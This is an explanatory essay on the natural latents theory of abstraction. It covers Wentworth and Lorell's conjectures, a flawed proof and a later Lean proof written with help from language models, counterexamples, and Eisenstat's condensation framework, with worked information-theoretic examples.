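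A commenter wasn't sure that this was a fault. A short paper with one decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the whole brain, so a few bits of evidence should sometimes change which abstractions a person uses. Alice and Bob could also settle their disagreement by looking at the strings. Wentworth and Lorell found partial remedies. One particular natural latent, which they construct by resampling each observable given the others, changes by a limited amount between similar distributions, though the limit is loose when there are many observables. Another version uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of reasoning that considers every computable hypothesis, and adds the difference between the agents' priors to the error.

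A more ordinary problem is that agents see different data. In a comment on *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a reader described three spreadsheets, A, B and AB. One agent gets A and AB, and the other gets B and AB. The second agent may have no variable for what the first learned from A alone, so the first agent's variable would have no translation. Wentworth fully agreed that the result was a toy model in this respect. This looks more serious for AI alignment than the problem with the million-bit strings, because people and AI systems learn from very different data.

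### Which parts, and which latents?

As with the two particles in the previous section, the result depends on how someone divides the system. If the block and the position within it replace the two observables in the block example, the shared bit disappears and the natural latent is a constant. The 2025 paper assumes that the agents agree on some division, so Wentworth still has to rely on his argument from locality.

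Even with a fixed division there may be far too many natural latents. Robert Adragna pointed out that every subset of a collection of dogs could have its own, such as one for the three-legged grey dogs, and asked which of them an advanced AI system would learn. Wentworth answered a similar worry by saying that latents spread over more of space and time are more likely to matter. What all cats have in common is relevant in many places, while the genome of one cat matters mainly to those who expect to be near that cat. The commenter who raised the worry replied that what cats share may not be what matters most about them. A mouse, for example, needs to avoid the cat every time. Wentworth's rule is sensible as a first guess, but it isn't part of the definition, and he acknowledged that an agent's own situation can override it. So the definition rules out arbitrary summaries of given observables,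 but it doesn't determine which observables to use.

This also limits how far natural latents can be properties of the world alone. Temperature and pressure are good summaries of a gas for anyone whose instruments measure large-scale properties. An observer who could track individual molecules very precisely might need other variables. For gases, Wentworth can reply that collisions soon make such detail useless. That reply is harder to make for windows or politeness, where the observer's interests have more influence on which observables are considered.

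### Evidence from people and networks

Wentworth and Lorell also point to the many human-interpretable features in neural networks as a sign of convergence. But people all live at the same physical scale, and the networks learn from human photographs and text, so the agreement may reflect what humans choose to record. A mind trained on data from other scales might not learn the same features.

Nobody appears to have tested mediation and redundancy directly in trained networks. The 2026 studies of similar representations instead mainly measure whether two networks arrange the same inputs in similar patterns. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that more capable language models still align better with vision models if the image captions are clean and informative, but a network's depth and width can distort such scores. In *Convergence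 Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored as more similar than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612. The closest work to a direct test is a system that de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) describe in *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network*. They trained it to separate the information that several vision tasks share from the details specific to each, so it can't show whether ordinary networks make that separation on their own.

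## Two questions left by natural latents: random noise and layered concepts

Natural latents come in a stochastic and a deterministic form, and only the deterministic form cleanly guarantees translation between agents. Wentworth and Lorell based an earlier version of their paper on the stochastic form and thought it mediocre because every result had an "ugly and confusing caveat". But they worried that the deterministic form might be too rare to matter, since many latents in ordinary models can't be determined exactly from observations. They conjectured, however, that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of about the same size.

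### The temperature, the mirror and the goosebumps

A reader suggested the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether somebody standing there has goosebumps. Suppose that the temperature is equally likely to be any of 16 whole degrees, and that both things happen only at the eight lowest. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the goosebumps by looking at the mirror. If they know only whether the mirror is foggy, checking for goosebumps tells them nothing more about the temperature. So the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because a foggy mirror still leaves eight possible temperatures, or 3 bits of uncertainty.

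The deterministic natural latent is a coarser variable that records only whether the temperature is among the eight lowest. If goosebumps appeared at the seven lowest temperatures instead, this variable would still explain the whole connection, and observing the skin would leave only 0.28 bits of uncertainty about its value. Another reader noted that the example depends on the two thresholds being nearly the same.

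When the errors are exactly zero, one can always find the coarser variable by drawing a line between a value of X₁ and a value of X₂ whenever the two can occur together, then giving each connected group of values its own label. By the redundancy condition, the two ends of each line give the same probabilities for Λ, so these probabilities are constant within each group. Either observable determines the label, and the label contains all the information in Λ about the observables, so the rest of Λ is noise.

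This argument fails when there are small errors. In the earlier block example, if a low value of X₁ had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring with a high value of X₂, a line would join the two blocks into one piece. The argument would then produce a constant, even though the block label would still be an excellent approximate natural latent.

### A proof and its failure

On 21 April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the conjecture. They would accept deterministic errors two or three times as large as the stochastic ones, and wanted a bound that held for errors of any size. On 22 August they closed the bounty with a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

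The first of the proof's two steps is resampling, which here means redrawing the latent once. In the bathroom, one discards the real temperature and draws a new one from those that fit the state of the mirror. The skin then provides no information about the new temperature that the mirror doesn't, so one of the two redundancy errors is exactly zero. A separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, was supposed to show that the other redundancy error grows at most ninefold.

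The second step picks a latent that is at least as good as the redrawn one on all three errors, and for which no error can shrink unless another grows. Wentworth and Lorell found that if two values of such a latent are compatible with the same state of the mirror, they give exactly the same probabilities for the mirror. Merging these values therefore increases none of the errors, and afterwards the mirror determines the latent. In this example, the merged values would be roughly "cold enough to fog the mirror" and "too warm to fog it".

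Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof hoping to improve its bound, and after about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in the resampling step. The proof first made all the errors tiny by replacing the latent with a constant most of the time, then used an approximation for small differences between probabilities. But the approximation works only when the ratio of the probabilities is close to 1, and shrinking the probabilities doesn't change their ratio. For example, 0.002 and 0.001 are close together, but their ratio is 2, and it is still 2 after both are divided by a thousand.

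In their first counterexample, the error grew more than tenfold. With Lorell's help, they soon found a family of cases in which the growth has no limit, so using a larger constant would not fix the step. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches but took them for rounding errors. In the discussion under the resampling post, they gave a chance of over 80% that this was a fundamental flaw in a large part of their theory.

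That was too pessimistic, because the counterexamples ruled out one way of proving the conjecture but did not disprove it. The translation theorem in the 2025 paper didn't depend on the conjecture. But it was no longer certain that the paper lost no generality by considering only deterministic latents.

### Partial results

Lorell soon repaired the resampling step by measuring errors differently. The errors in bits used so far are all cases of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the disagreement between two distributions using the probabilities of only one of them. It can therefore miss a large disagreement about an outcome to which that distribution assigns a low probability. Lorell instead used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, and proved on 31 October 2025 that no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of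 the original errors. The original conjecture, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, remained open.

Gillen and Harwood kept the original units and looked at the simplest deterministic latents. As in the block example, each has only one kind of error. A constant has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), a copy of X₁ has a redundancy error of H(X₁ | X₂), and a copy of X₂ has a redundancy error of H(X₂ | X₁). So there is always a deterministic latent whose largest error is at most the smallest of these three numbers. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood also showed that any latent computed from the two observables together has redundancy errors of at most H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁).

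The hope was to show that whenever all three numbers are large, every stochastic latent must also do badly. A reader gave a counterexample with two strings of 2k random bits, whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is an exact natural latent, yet each of the three numbers is k bits.

For two yes-or-no observables, each with even odds, the approach almost worked. In January 2026 Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen published a near-complete proof that, in this case, the total deterministic error is at most about 1.82 times the total stochastic error. Their worst case is equivalent to a coin toss and a record of it that is wrong 11% of the time. A constant latent and a latent that copies either the toss or the record each have a total error of 0.5 bits. A stochastic latent can reduce the total to about 0.275 bits. It matches the toss and the record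 about 95% of the time when they agree, and is a fair coin flip when they disagree.

Long searches over three-valued observables found nothing worse, which Harwood and Gillen took as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. They had no good leads on a general proof, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

### The proof of August 2026

It took seven months. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof that language models had helped to write in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that there is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function f of the observables satisfies

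I(X₁; X₂ | f) + H(f | X₁) + H(f | X₂) ≤ C × [ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the total deterministic error of f, and the right side is C times the total stochastic error of Λ. The same f works for every Λ, and the same C works for every distribution.

Lorell had spent about a month trying different ways of using the models, and published no prose version of the proof, calling it unfit for "even impolite human company". It is therefore important that the statement at the top of the file expresses the intended theorem, because a computer can also verify a proof of the wrong one. A reader who had earlier written the conjecture in Lean independently, without AI, connected the new proof to that version, and the proof passed the check there too. Nobody has reported a fault in it.

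The first value of C was 1,771. Contributors lowered it to 698 and then to 96, and AI systems again did much of the work. A further result shows that C must be at least 1.948, so the 1.82 from the two-valued case wasn't the worst possible. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

The size of the constant matters a lot in practice. For the stick measured 10,000 times, with the measurements split into two halves, the true length is a stochastic natural latent with a total error of about 1 bit. With C at 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below 96 bits, which is useless because even a constant latent has an error of only 13.6 bits. Yet the length to the nearest tenth of a millimetre has a total deterministic error of about 1.5 bits. So the theorem settles the question in principle, since the deterministic errors go to zero as the stochastic ones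 do, but for now its bound is of little use for systems with errors of ordinary size. A proof with a small constant might also show how to find f, which the present proof doesn't do in a way people can follow.

The theorem also has to allow some trading between the errors, because sometimes every deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one has much larger redundancy errors. Take a coin toss and a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time, and let Λ show the toss 1% of the time and a blank otherwise. Λ explains 1% of the shared information and has a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. A constant explains none of the shared information, so it mediates slightly worse than Λ. Any other deterministic latent has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without limit as Λ shows the toss more rarely.

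Another contributor has since proved a version for any number of observables, again in Lean, with a bound that depends on that number. The result covers both strong and weak redundancy. The contributor said the problem had been a fun challenge but wasn't especially important to the wider study of natural abstractions.

### Is there always a largest redundant variable?

In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had offered a second bounty, for a stronger claim. They wanted to show that any two observables have a maximal redundant variable, Ω. Such a variable is itself approximately redundant, is nearly a function of the observables, and contains almost everything that any other redundant variable reveals about them. The claim would have implied the first conjecture, so a solution could earn both prizes. When the errors are zero, the label of the connected pieces is such a variable.

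Grisha Pochuev found a counterexample to the version with errors. Let X₁ be a string of n random bits, and let X₂ be a copy of it that is entirely blank with a small probability ε. Each bit of the string is redundant with an error of ε, so Ω has to contain nearly all of them. If Ω still contains the whole string when the copy is blank, it has n bits that X₂ lacks, and its error is nε. If it doesn't, Ω reveals whether the copy is blank, which can't be learned from X₁, and its error is about ε log₂(1/ε) bits. For a long enough string and a small enough ε, both errors exceed any fixed multiple of ε.

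This rules out the kind of bound the bounty asked for, but a slightly weaker one is still possible because the second error is small. If ε is one in a thousand, using X₂ as Ω gives an error of 0.011 bits, however long the string is. The August theorem is also unaffected, because it is weaker than the claim that failed and doesn't imply it.

### One latent for each set of observables

Even a perfect natural latent is a single variable, but concepts usually come in layers, such as animals, dogs and one particular dog. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation instead has a separate latent for every non-empty set of observables. Abram Demski, who wrote an introduction to the theory, considers its goals and methods similar to those of Wentworth's research.

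Suppose a drawing contains 36 points in four clusters of nine, and the clusters form two groups of two. Ten random binary digits give each point's position. The first four digits are the same for all 36 points, the next three are the same within each group, the next two are the same within each cluster, and the last is chosen separately for each point. Of the about 69 billion non-empty sets of points, only 43 need a latent that isn't constant: the whole drawing, the two groups, the four clusters and the 36 single points.

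In general, write Y_B for the latent of the set B. The latents whose sets include a given observable must together determine that observable. To answer a question about a set A of observables, one looks up every latent whose set overlaps with A. The cost is

cost(A) = Σ H(Y_B | latents of all larger sets containing B), summed over every B that overlaps with A

Because the entropy is conditional, the total entropy doesn't count the same information twice. For example, someone who looks up a cluster has already looked up its group. The total can't be lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the observables in A, because the latents determine them. A condensation is perfect if the total equals H(X_A) for every set A.

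The table compares three ways of storing the drawing, in bits:

| Points in question | Entropy | Layered latents | One latent for all shared digits | No shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Two in the same cluster | 11 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| Two in different clusters of one group | 13 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| Two in different groups | 16 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| All 36 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 360 |

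A single latent with all 18 shared digits describes the whole drawing as well as the layers do. But using it to describe one point means looking up nine digits about other groups and clusters. The score penalises this because it counts every possible question, not only the one about the whole drawing.

For a perfect score, each observable in a set B must by itself determine the set's latent, Y_B. Also, once the latents of all larger sets containing B are known, Y_B must carry no information about any other latent, except those of sets inside B.

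### When two condensations agree

Suppose two agents have different perfect condensations of the same observables. By Eisenstat's theorem, for any set A, the latents of A and of every set containing A in one model determine the corresponding latents in the other. These bundles of latents match, but individual latents may differ. One agent's latent for a cluster might hold only the cluster's two digits, while another's holds the first nine digits of every point in it. Both latents take 2 bits to encode once the group and the drawing are known, and both bundles contain the same nine digits.

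The reason is close to the central theorem about natural latents, which is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose A contains two observables. In the first model, each observable determines the whole bundle for A, so the bundle is redundant. In the second model, the bundle for A mediates between the two observables. The second bundle therefore determines the first, and the same argument with the models swapped shows that the first determines the second. The argument extends to larger sets by adding observables one at a time.

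With only two observables, the bundle for the pair is a single latent, and the theorem reduces to the agreement between two natural latents. Results from March 2026 connect the theories in both directions. A deterministic natural latent Λ with errors of at most ε becomes a condensation when Λ serves as the latent for the pair and X₁ and X₂ serve as their own latents. Describing X₁ alone then takes H(Λ) + H(X₁ | Λ), which exceeds H(X₁) by H(Λ | X₁), or at most ε. For the pair, the excess is H(Λ | X₁, X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), which is at most 2ε.

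Conversely, the latents of all sets with at least two members in a perfect condensation together form a weak natural latent. Given these latents, the observables are independent. Removing one observable leaves at least one member in every such set, and that member determines the set's latent. For the drawing, the weak natural latent consists of the 18 shared digits. It isn't a strong natural latent, because one point reveals only nine of them. Condensation also records which points each digit belongs to, and the weak natural latent loses this information.

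### What a single observation has to reveal

The first requirement for a perfect score is that every observable must reveal, by itself, the latent of every set it belongs to. Flips of a coin with unknown bias fall far short of this. Storing the bias precisely enough to be useful for 1,000 flips takes four or five bits, while one flip carries at most one bit. Including a latent for the bias therefore means that questions about a single flip take far too many bits to answer. Without the latent, the flips take 1,000 bits together, although their entropy is only about 726 bits if every bias is equally likely. Weak natural latents can handle this case because they only require 999 flips together to reveal the bias.

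Grouping the flips into two large batches helps here too, but someone has to choose the batches. Like natural latents, condensation depends on the choice of observables and has trouble with noise. For a coin toss and a record of it that is wrong 10% of the time, storing the toss in a shared latent takes 0.47 bits more than necessary for questions about the record alone, and using separate latents takes 0.53 bits more than necessary for questions about both.

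This measure counts bits and does not include the work of finding or using the latents. With 36 observables, nobody could check all 69 billion sets one by one. The 43 useful sets were obvious in the drawing only because the example was built around them.
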